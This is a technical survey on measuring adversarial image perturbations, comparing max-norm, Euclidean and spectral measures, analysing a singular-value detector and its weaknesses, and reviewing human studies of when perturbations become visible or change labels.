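Defenders of the max-norm can use the corner-pixel example against Euclidean distance. On a 200 by 200 grey image, a change of 0.005 to every pixel, just over one brightness step, has a Euclidean length of 1. So does turning a single pixel from black to white. The first change is practically invisible and the second leaves a white dot, so Euclidean length does not match what people see either.

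A larger Euclidean budget lets an attacker draw a larger dot on the image. A budget that allows a change of eight brightness steps everywhere also lets the attacker turn one whole pixel of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white, or a 7 by 7 pixel square of a 224 by 224 colour image. The max-norm budget of 8/255 allows neither of these changes.

The other difficulty is image size. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, although the perturbations looked equally strong. A tester who kept the limit of 4.6 for the large images would allow a root-mean-square change of only 0.023 per pixel, while the attack requires about 0.16. The tester could then wrongly conclude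 that the classifier is robust.

Dividing the length by √n, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, corrects for this, and the two perturbations then measure 0.164 and 0.155. But it does not protect individual pixels. With a root-mean-square budget of 0.155, an attacker can still turn a 31 by 31 pixel square of the 200 by 200 image from black to white.

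## The case for measuring singular values

The singular values of a perturbation depend on how the pixel changes are arranged, while its Euclidean length does not. Kumar argued in 2018 that singular values can separate attacked images from clean ones. In ordinary pictures, a few large singular values account for most of the image. A small perturbation can change these only slightly, but it can change the many small ones by a large factor.

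Kumar measures the share of an image that the k largest singular values carry by their energy, the sum of their squares:

(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s_P²).

In Kumar's 28 by 28 picture of the digit 2, the first five singular values are much larger than the other 23. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

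The spectral norm of the perturbation E matters because it limits how much each singular value of the image can change. Kumar uses max-norm budgets for the attacks in the paper's experiments and does not propose a spectral budget for attackers.

### How far singular values can move

Write ŝᵢ for the singular values of the attacked image X + E. Weyl's bound is

|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ spectral norm of E, for every i.

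The bound |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ holds because sᵢ is the spectral distance from X to Z, the nearest matrix of rank at most i − 1. By the triangle inequality, Z is within sᵢ + ‖E‖ of X + E. The matrix of rank at most i − 1 nearest to X + E is at least as close as Z, so ŝᵢ ≤ sᵢ + ‖E‖. Swapping X and X + E gives sᵢ ≤ ŝᵢ + ‖E‖.

Mirsky's bound covers all the singular values together:

√((ŝ₁ − s₁)² + (ŝ₂ − s₂)² + …) ≤ Frobenius norm of E.

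The bound follows from expanding the squared Frobenius norm of E, the difference between the two images, as the sum of all ŝᵢ² and all sᵢ² minus 2⟨X, X + E⟩. By von Neumann's trace inequality, the inner product is at most s₁ŝ₁ + s₂ŝ₂ + …, so the squared norm is at least the sum of the squared differences (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)².

A CIFAR-10 channel with an average brightness of 0.5 has a largest singular value of at least 32 × 0.5 = 16. A random-sign perturbation of 8/255 has a spectral norm of about 0.35, so it can change that value by at most about 2%. A uniform shift of the same size has a spectral norm of 1.004 and can change it by 6%. But the random-sign perturbation could raise a singular value of 0.1 to 0.45 or reduce it to zero.

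Weyl's bound is a worst case. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, 2013) shows that random noise usually moves the largest singular value much less. For an n by n matrix of rank r with a large enough leading singular value, random signs of ±1 raise that value by at most a constant times √r with high probability, while Weyl's bound allows about 2√n. An attacker who chooses the signs can raise it more than random signs do.

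For small perturbations, a first-order formula estimates the change itself:

ŝᵢ ≈ sᵢ + uᵢᵀEvᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the column and row profiles that belong to sᵢ. Kumar prints the product as vᵢᵀEuᵢ, with the profiles exchanged. For the image with rows (0, 5) and (0, 0), raising the 5 to 6 raises the only non-zero singular value by 1. The formula above gives 1, and the printed one gives 0. The slip does not affect Kumar's argument, because neither product can exceed the spectral norm of E. The change therefore has the same limit for every singular value, and it can be a much larger fraction of a small one.

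### How far singular vectors can turn

A perturbation also turns the profiles uᵢ and vᵢ, which are called singular vectors. Wedin's theorem limits the angle. Kumar gives it as

sine of the angle ≤ 2‖E‖ / max(|sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁|, |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|),

so the denominator is the larger of the two gaps to the neighbouring singular values. It should be the smaller one. O'Rourke and colleagues, whom Kumar cites for the theorem, have the minimum of the gaps in the denominator and a factor of 4 in the numerator. The version in *Exploiting Low-Rank Objective Structure in Discrete Quadratic Optimization* (2026) also uses the smallest separation.

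A counterexample to the printed bound comes from adding one large singular value to an example by O'Rourke and colleagues:

```
      | 10   0    0  |           | 0    0    0  |
X  =  |  0  1.1   0  |     E  =  | 0  −0.1  0.1 |
      |  0   0   0.9 |           | 0   0.1  0.1 |
```

The singular vectors for the singular value 1.1 turn by 45 degrees, so the sine of the angle is 0.71. The spectral norm of E is 0.14 and the two gaps are 8.9 and 0.2, so the printed bound would limit the sine to 0.03. With the smaller gap and the factor 4, the bound is 2.8, which is true but gives no information because no sine exceeds 1.

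Kumar's conclusion that singular vectors are stable when their singular values are widely spaced still holds, provided each value is far from its neighbours on both sides. The claim that the other vectors turn a lot needs separate support, because an upper bound on how far they turn doesn't show that they turn that far. Kumar's plot for the digit 2 provides some evidence, since the vectors from about the fifth onwards change considerably.

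In the counterexample, X + E has the same singular values as X, namely 10, 1.1 and 0.9. A perturbation can therefore alter an image without changing its singular values, and a detector that uses only singular values will miss it.

### The detection test

Kumar's detector needs clean training images, but no information about the network or the attack. It works as follows:

1. Set α = 0.01 and find the smallest index m at which the singular value is at most α times the largest one in 95% of the training images.
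2. Compute the tail energy ρ = s_m² + … + s_P² of every training image.
3. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of these energies as the limits L and U.
4. Accept a new image as clean if its ρ lies between L and U, and flag it as adversarial otherwise.

The test is designed to flag about 10% of clean images. Kumar ran it against FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack. The momentum attack steps along an average of the current and earlier gradients, and it won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS competition. The table gives the share of attacked images that the test flagged.

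| Budget | MNIST, each attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 81% | 79% | 78% |

The test failed against FGSM with a budget of 0.0001. Kumar expected this because the method assumes that the perturbation is at least comparable to the image's small singular values.

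The MNIST thresholds explain both results. U is 0.0027, and L is 8.27 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives the perturbation an energy of 784 × 0.01² = 0.078, or 29 times U. If the clean image has no tail energy, putting even a tenth of this in the tail is enough for the test to flag the image. Changing each pixel by 0.0001 gives a total energy of 0.000008, about 0.3% of U.

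Images that already have some tail energy need a small correction. The square root of ρ is the Frobenius distance from the image to the nearest matrix of rank at most m − 1, so a perturbation can raise √ρ by up to its own Frobenius norm. At a budget of 0.0001 that norm is 0.0028, which could raise ρ from 0.0027 to 0.0030 for a digit at the upper threshold. Kumar says the change in ρ is of order ε², but for digits that already have tail energy it is of order ε. The test still misses nearly all perturbations at this budget, because few digits are that close to the threshold.

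This failure matters little for stored images. A change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a brightness step, so rounding to 8 bits removes it. The perturbation's total energy reaches U when each pixel changes by 0.0019, or about half a step, which is also roughly the smallest change that survives rounding.

On CIFAR-10, detection falls from 90% to about 80% as the budget rises from 0.01 to 0.3. It should improve, because the largest possible energy of the perturbation grows by a factor of 900. Kumar attributes the lower rates on CIFAR-10 to the dataset, where others had also found attacks harder to detect, but does not explain why detection falls as the budget grows. The budgets apply to pre-processed pixels, so they do not convert directly into brightness steps.

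A 10% false alarm rate would also be a serious burden in practice. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, the test flags about a hundred clean images for every attacked one. Half of these false alarms come from the lower limit L. An attack that changes every pixel normally raises the tail energy, so the test would probably miss few additional attacks without L.

### Noise and attacks that avoid the tail

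Kumar calls the metric universal because it needs no adjustment between attacks, but the experiments cover only one family of attacks. All three attacks tested move pixels along the signs of a gradient within a max-norm budget, and such perturbations tend to spread their energy over many singular values. Kumar left out the Carlini–Wagner attack, considering PGD slightly better at producing adversarial images.

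Random noise should also trigger the test. Suppose a clean digit has rank m − 1, so its tail energy is zero, and noise then moves each pixel up or down by ε at random. For small ε, the new tail energy is roughly the energy of the noise outside the digit's row and column patterns. On average this is t²ε², where t is the number of singular values in the tail. With ε = 0.01 and six singular values in the tail, the average is 0.0036, which is above U.

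MNIST has a longer tail than that. Its makers scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box inside the 28 by 28 image, so at least eight of the 28 singular values of a clean digit are zero. With eight, the expected tail energy is 0.0064. Kumar reports results for clean and attacked images but not for noisy ones. Soleymani and colleagues added random pixel noise to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which strongly raised several measures of rank. A noisy camera sensor could therefore trigger the alarm without any attack.

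The blank border also makes MNIST an unusually easy dataset for this kind of detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a related test in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), based on principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much of the variation across a collection of images they explain. They found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the low-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that on MNIST this difference is an artefact of the dataset rather than a property of adversarial images themselves.

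An attacker who knows about Kumar's test can avoid it. Let the perturbation be a weighted sum of the image's own leading patterns,

E = t₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + t_{m−1}u_{m−1}v_{m−1}ᵀ.

Then X + E has the singular values s₁ + t₁, s₂ + t₂ and so on up to index m − 1, followed by the original tail. As long as the changed values stay above the tail, ρ does not change, however large the weights are. The attacker can no longer use most of the possible directions, and may need a larger perturbation to fool the network.

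### Rotation, compression and visibility

Kumar also uses singular values to explain three observations about adversarial images. The first is that rotating a picture does not remove the perturbation. Kumar models the rotation as PXQᵀ, where P and Q are orthogonal matrices (matrices that preserve lengths and angles). This operation preserves the singular values. If X = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the image, PU is also orthogonal, as Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness*, so S still holds the singular values.

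Rotating a picture, however, can change its singular values unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. Multiplying by P mixes whole rows and multiplying by Q mixes whole columns, but rotation moves each pixel to a position that depends on both its row and its column. For example, a horizontal line of three pixels in a 3 by 3 image has rank one and a single non-zero singular value, √3. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diagonal line, which has rank three and singular values 1, 1 and 1.

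Even where the model applies, it shows only that Kumar's detector would give the same result before and after the rotation. Whether the network still mislabels the image depends on the network. The Athalye and Sutskever study that Kumar cites for the observation concerns adversarial examples designed to survive such changes.

Second, compressing an image can undo a small attack. Kumar calls a perturbation extremely small if some k meets two conditions. The perturbation's spectral norm must be much smaller than the image's first k singular values and the gaps below them, and the image rebuilt from those k values must keep its label. The first k singular values and vectors of the attacked image are then close to the original ones, so discarding the rest should restore the label. The gap condition covers both neighbours of each vector, so the error in the printed version of Wedin's theorem does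 not affect this argument.

The bounds show that the leading part of the image stays "close" to the original in the sense that it changes little relative to its own size, but this is true under any adversarial perturbation. If E is a small multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ, it meets the first two conditions and compression removes none of it. To explain why the label returns, one would also have to show that compression discards the part of E that fooled the network.

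The conditions are also very strict for large photographs. Jere and colleagues found in 2020 that the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet networks levels off only when about 100 singular values per channel remain, so take k = 100. If each of the first 100 gaps is at least g, then s₁₀₀ is at least g, s₉₉ at least 2g, and so on, and the energy is at least

g² × (1² + 2² + … + 100²) = 338,350 g².

A 224 by 224 channel has an energy of at most 50,176, reached when every pixel is fully bright, so g cannot exceed 0.385 in any image. An FGSM perturbation that moves every pixel by 4/255 has a spectral norm of at least √224 × 4/255 = 0.235, which is not much smaller than 0.385. Kumar's explanation therefore cannot account for such an attack at k = 100, though it could apply to fainter attacks or to images that keep their label at a much lower rank.

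The compression study that Kumar set out to explain used JPEG, which does not compute singular values. JPEG divides the image into 8 by 8 pixel blocks and stores fine patterns coarsely. A faint checkerboard over the whole image has rank one and can have a larger singular value than most of the image's own patterns, so discarding the smallest singular values may keep the checkerboard while JPEG removes much of it. The two methods partly overlap, because Jere and colleagues show that an image containing only frequencies from a k by k window has rank at most k.

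Other researchers have used low-rank structure directly for defence. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes truncating an image's singular values to remove perturbations. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), Awasthi, Jain and colleagues use low-rank representations of images to train networks with proven guarantees against Euclidean perturbations.

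The third observation is that people do not notice adversarial perturbations. Kumar thinks this is because the large singular values and their vectors probably matter most to human vision, and attacks barely affect them. An experiment by Soleymani and colleagues gives this some support. They added strong noise to a handwritten 5 but kept the noise within the digit's own singular directions, which made the digit look more like an 8. Ordinary pixel noise was barely noticeable. But the network still recognised the digit with the strong noise as a 5 and mislabelled the one with pixel noise.

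However, an image can look different even when its singular values barely change. Kumar's one-pixel change makes people read a 6 as a 5, although Weyl's bound implies that no singular value moves by more than about 1% of the image's length. *SRAP* (2026), which perturbs photographs to protect them from face-swapping software, keeps only the leading singular components of its perturbations. The paper similarly notes that the best low-rank approximation minimises reconstruction error, which is not the same as perceptual quality.

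### Which singular directions networks use

An attacker can gain from changing an image's small singular values only if the network uses them. Jere and colleagues tested whether networks do by truncating 1,000 ImageNet photographs to every possible rank and classifying the results. For an ordinary network, accuracy rose sharply between rank 50 and rank 100, although the added components contribute almost nothing a person would recognise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at about rank 15 of 32. Adversarially trained networks depended much less on the small singular values. They were less accurate than ordinary networks on full images, but outperformed them by more than 20 percentage points on strongly truncated ones.

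Jere and colleagues also trained networks on images without their largest singular values. When they removed the three largest from every CIFAR-10 training image, the network correctly labelled 28% of complete test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. When they removed the ten largest, accuracy was 11%. The smaller components therefore contain some information that generalises to new images, but not much on their own.

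Training only on the large singular values had different effects on the two datasets. The attack in this table is a targeted 20-step PGD attack with a max-norm budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Accuracy on complete images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, complete | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 20 | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 5 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet, complete | 78.4% | 95.9% |
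| ImageNet, rank 100 | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, rank 30 | 69.1% | 73.2% |

Low-rank training made the ImageNet networks less accurate and somewhat harder to attack, but it gave practically no protection on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore learn from the leading components alone and still be vulnerable. Jere and colleagues note that adversarial training works better.

Image rank has been proposed as a measure of robustness that fits human vision better than the usual norms, partly because truncating an image to a given rank produces exactly one result. This makes rank convenient for testing a network on blurred images, but less suitable as an attack budget, because an attacker needs a set of perturbations to choose from.

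An earlier study, *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2019), tested detection on ImageNet, whereas Kumar's test covered only the two small datasets. The 2019 study analysed the components of each image separately and identified adversarial images with 93.36% accuracy across several attacks and networks.

It is less clear that attacks concentrate on the very smallest components. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the top principal components of the training data contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, which agrees with the general picture, but that the components in the middle of the ranking contribute most individually. These are components of a whole dataset, so the result does not transfer directly to the singular values of one image.

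Singular vectors matter too. Li and colleagues took attacked CIFAR-10 images and replaced their singular values with those of the clean originals, keeping the attacked vectors. For four kinds of adversarially trained network, this raised robust accuracy only slightly against PGD but considerably against the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Much of a PGD perturbation's effect must therefore depend on the vectors, which Kumar's test ignores. The gains against the other two attacks may be larger because almost any change to the image can easily undo an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary.

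More recently, researchers have asked whether perturbations themselves have low rank. Savostianova and colleagues observed in 2024 that PGD often changes only some of an image's singular values. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of bird photographs. Both groups treat this as evidence of low rank, but the inference is unreliable. In the counterexample to the printed Wedin bound, none of the image's singular values change, yet the perturbation has two equal singular values and so is not concentrated in one pattern.

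Liu and colleagues also prove that each gradient is a combination of at most C vectors, where C is the number of classes. This limits the dimension of the space containing the flattened gradients, but not the rank of a single gradient arranged as a matrix. Even one vector can have full rank when arranged as a 224 by 224 image.

In a more direct test, they kept the top 20% of the singular values of Carlini–Wagner perturbations for 1,000 images, and the median Euclidean length rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably strengthened the truncated ones until they worked again. If so, a fifth of the components was enough for an attack only 7% longer. *SRAP* reports that PGD attacks from independent random starts share leading singular directions, with the best agreement at around 45 components, so the perturbations have a reproducible structure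 that random noise lacks.

Low rank may also reflect what networks learn. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network converges to a rank that matches the clean data even when the training data are noisy. The proof does not extend to deeper networks.

Soleymani and colleagues (November 2026) make the most direct comparison of directions. They begin with a theorem about batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature across a batch of images. In a deep network with such layers, a perturbation that raises the rank of the input can change the label even if the perturbation's size shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem applies to specially constructed inputs and weights, and the differences between random pairs of nearby inputs did not grow in the same way. The input matrix has one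 row per image in the batch, so its rank describes the batch rather than a single image.

They treated single images as matrices and compared four kinds of random noise with the same Frobenius norm before clipping. One kind changed each pixel independently, and another changed only the image's singular values and kept its singular vectors. The other two repeated one random profile across all rows or all columns. Noise that kept the singular vectors did the least damage to accuracy and confidence on all three datasets. This suggests that an attacker who stays within the leading directions to avoid Kumar's test would need a larger perturbation to do the same damage. However, random noise is only indirect evidence about an optimised attack.

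Row and column noise often caused failures as early as pixel noise did, although it has rank one and hardly raises the rank of the image. Its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm, whereas the spectral norm of pixel noise on a 28 by 28 image is only about 38% of its Frobenius norm. So neither the rank nor the spectral norm of the noise predicted the damage in these experiments. The mildest noise differed from the rest in its alignment with the image's singular vectors, which no norm of the noise alone can measure.

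## The case against relying on one norm

The norm of a perturbation does not depend on the image or the viewer. Critics therefore treat norms as stand-ins for human perception, as *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) does for Lp norms when the inputs are images. Researchers have seldom justified this substitution. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with over 100 citations, that used Lp norms on pixels in their attacks. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason.

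### Noticing a change and changing the label

A perturbation can be small in the sense that nobody notices it, or in the sense that people still give the image its original label. Often only one of these is true. Speckles added to a photograph of a dog are visible, but people still label it a dog. A 6 altered into a 5 has a new label, but may look normal to someone who never saw the original.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes two tests in its definition of adversarial examples that no pixel norm limits. First, the attack must not change the label that people most often choose. Second, when people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), the average rating for attacked images must be within a set tolerance of the average for real ones. The second test, which measures whether people notice the changes, matters most when a person inspects images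 before or alongside the classifier, and if nobody does, only the first test matters.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, say that a budget should contain every image that people find similar to the original and no others. A budget that leaves out similar images misses some inconspicuous attacks, while one that includes dissimilar images may require a classifier to keep a label that people would change.

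### What each norm misses

The max-norm and the Frobenius norm depend only on the sizes of the pixel changes, so shuffling the pixels of the perturbation E changes neither norm. Suppose an attacker brightens half the pixels of a 32 by 32 grey image by 8/255 and darkens the other half by the same amount. Scattering the brighter and darker pixels at random produces fine grain. Putting all the brighter pixels on the left and all the darker ones on the right produces a vertical step of 16 brightness levels. The max-norm is 0.031 and the Frobenius norm is 1.004 in both cases, but the spectral norm is about 0.35 for the grain and 1.004 for the step.

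The spectral and nuclear norms stay the same when the rows or columns of the perturbation matrix E are reordered. For example, brightening an 8 by 8 pixel square by 0.1 gives a rank-one perturbation with a max-norm of 0.1 and spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of 0.8. Shuffling the rows and columns can move the 64 changed pixels to the points where eight scattered rows cross eight scattered columns. The solid square becomes a set of separate dots, but the rank and all four norms stay the same.

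Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but the change is large in every norm. For example, if a 32 by 32 greyscale image is black to the left of a vertical edge and white to the right, shifting it right by one pixel turns one white pixel in each row black.

| Edge in the image | Max-norm | Spectral | Frobenius | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
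| Diagonal | 1 | 1 | 5.66 | 32 |

When the edge is vertical, the changed pixels fill one column, so the perturbation has rank one. When the edge is diagonal, they form a diagonal line, and the perturbation has 32 singular values of 1. In both cases, the max-norm is about 32 times the common budget of 8/255, and the Frobenius norm is about 11 times the leaderboard's Euclidean budget of 0.5. The spectral and nuclear norms also depend strongly on the edge's direction, even though the direction makes little difference to a viewer.

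Sharif and colleagues give figures for two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly to fool a network. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed. The Euclidean distance was at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4, and the largest change was at least 0.87.

A single pixel can also change what an image means. Kumar demonstrates this with a 6 that becomes a 5, and one can draw a similar pair on a grid of three by five pixels:

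```
# # #        # # #
# . .        # . .
# # #        # # #
# . #        . . #
# # #        # # #
```

Only one entry of E is non-zero, so all four norms equal the size of that entry, which is 1 if the pixel goes from full ink to blank. Nearly any max-norm budget rules out this change, but a spectral or Frobenius budget of 1 allows it. A full change to one pixel is less than 1% of the image's Euclidean length, as in Kumar's pair, only if the squared pixel values sum to more than 10,000. This can happen when a tiny digit stands on a large white page and white is counted as 1. For the 6 above, with ink counted as 1, the change is 29% of the length.

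### When people change the label

Evidence from handwritten digits gives the max-norm some support. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched MNIST for similar images with different labels, excluding 1s because many look like 7s. A 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance. By these measures, a digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. In the max-norm, both pairs were almost 1 apart, the maximum possible distance.

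Sharif and colleagues tested attacks that deliberately use the budget to confuse people. They asked 399 participants to label 25 images each, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images with changes of similar size designed to mislead people as well.

For the digits, a member of the team made the third set by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm attacked the network while lowering the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The attacks aimed only at the network raised the SSIM. The table's last three columns give the share of correct labels.

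| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is the clearest. People scored 3%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so they were reading a different digit, and their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5. On the CIFAR-10 images designed to fool people, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many pictures had become hard to recognise without looking like something else.

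Some correct answers were probably guesses. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a similar labelling test with a "Cannot tell" button, added to separate recognition from guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise a max-norm image had picked one of the ten labels at random, a score of 36% would mean people recognised only 29% of the images.

The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. A Euclidean distance of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's limit, and a max-norm distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people, though it might also stop some attacks on the network.

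On MNIST, a change within the standard max-norm budget can make people see a different digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) started from 100 test digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each, their algorithm slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, then used the closest match to guide the change. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. At a max-norm of 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of digits and manual editing on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

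Under any max-norm budget below 0.5, a threshold at 0.5 still separates ink (1) from paper (0) and recovers the original image. But people respond to local contrast, so ink and paper may not stay distinguishable to them. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and darken the paper around it from 0 to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of 0.2. A new stroke at 0.4 on untouched paper has twice that contrast.

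A perturbation within a max-norm limit can change which digit people see in an image. A classifier that keeps the old label then counts as robust, although people would call it wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test digits under any perturbation with a max-norm of up to 0.4. The guarantee was valid, but it covered images that no longer showed the original digit. On altered digits within that limit, the network agreed with people in 60% of cases when an algorithm had made the changes and in 12% when a person had.

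A safe budget is easier to set for photographs. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird visible. The leaderboard's max-norm budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows a Euclidean distance of at most 6.1 on a 224 by 224 colour image, so it excludes this replacement. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs too once networks can withstand much larger perturbations.

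### When people notice a change

Sen and colleagues measured when a change to an image becomes visible. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened a perturbation step by step until it was just noticeable. Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns, including ones made with FGSM and PGD. If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable perturbations of one photograph would have the same size in that norm.

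Neither the max-norm nor the Frobenius norm consistently matched the point at which people noticed a change. In an image of a cat, with pixel values from 0 to 255, people noticed a change to an 8 by 12 pixel rectangle at a median of 35 brightness steps, but a change to a 101 by 101 pixel square at a median of 12. The max-norm at which people noticed a change therefore depended on the size of the changed area. The Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, varied too. In an image of a macaw, the median length at which people noticed the change was about 1,049 for projected gradient descent (PGD) and 4,402 for an equal change to every pixel value.

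Another comparison is evidence against every Lp norm. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values of the cat photograph by equal amounts, either at random positions or around the eyes. As in the shuffling example, the two patterns have the same size in every Lp norm when their strength is equal. People needed a median of 62 steps to notice the scattered changes but only 37 for those around the eyes.

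In the panda image, participants noticed the change to the central square at a median of 6 steps and the change to the whole picture at 9.5. No Lp norm can explain this, because extending a change to more pixels never lowers its norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out. Of the measures they tested, the L3 norm came closest to a constant threshold, but its values still varied considerably. They did not test the spectral or nuclear norm.

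Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, obtained a better result for Euclidean distance. They made 360 attacked images from 12 photographs, using six attacks at five strengths each. In a laboratory, 18 people compared every attacked image with its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues checked how well fifteen image-fidelity measures and three Lp distances reproduced the ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means a measure orders the images exactly as people do.

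| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.958 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| Number of changed pixels | 0.915 |
| Max-norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable. Their data support this for the max-norm, which came last among the 18 measures, but Euclidean distance tied with PSNR for second place. The tie was inevitable because, for images of one size, PSNR depends only on Euclidean distance and falls as it grows. Euclidean distance came ninth in linear correlation, calculated after fitting a curve to each measure, with 0.914 against 0.977 for MAD.

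The two experiments are compatible. Fezza and colleagues used images whose changes ranged from undetectable to severe, and almost any measure of the total change will rank images fairly well over so wide a range. Sen and colleagues compared only perturbations at the limit of visibility, where an attacker who wants to escape notice would work and where the position and shape of the change matter more.

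Three newer studies tested perturbations of the sizes that attack papers commonly use. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge 50 bird photographs each, one at a time. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw face photographs beside their perturbed copies and could also answer that the two were the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that take both images and text. Participants in that study sorted 25 attacked and 25 clean images.

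| Images and task | Attacked images spotted at 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, one at a time | over 80% | not tested |
| Faces, beside the original | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| M-Attack-V2, mixed with clean images | 27.4% | 42% |

The common budget of 8/255 is therefore not reliably invisible. The detection rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different images, attacks and tasks. They also depend on how readily people suspect that an image has been altered. Four out of five of Redgrave and Czajka's images were perturbed, so a participant who suspected every image would have spotted every attack. Their participants still missed almost all changes of 1/255.

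Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their perturbations are. In a second test of M-Attack-V2, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of M-Attack. Every image was perturbed, and the four rates had to average 50% because each person picked half the images. The percentages therefore rank the attacks by visibility but do not show how often people would notice the perturbations unprompted.

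One response is to choose a separate budget for each application. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical examples and voted on which budgets seemed imperceptible, settling on 16/255 for the max-norm and 2 for Euclidean length. The volunteers who compared faces spotted 88.3% of perturbations at 16/255, so a budget chosen by eye for one kind of image may not suit another.

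### Perceptual distances

The main alternatives to norms are distances designed to agree with human judgments of similarity. Some, such as SSIM and MAD, use formulas based on known properties of vision. Learned perceptual distances compare the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. The best known, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), adds up the differences in activations at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgments of which images look alike.

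*RAID* (2025), which presents a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for max-norm budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It cautions that people may still be able to see the change when the LPIPS distance is low.

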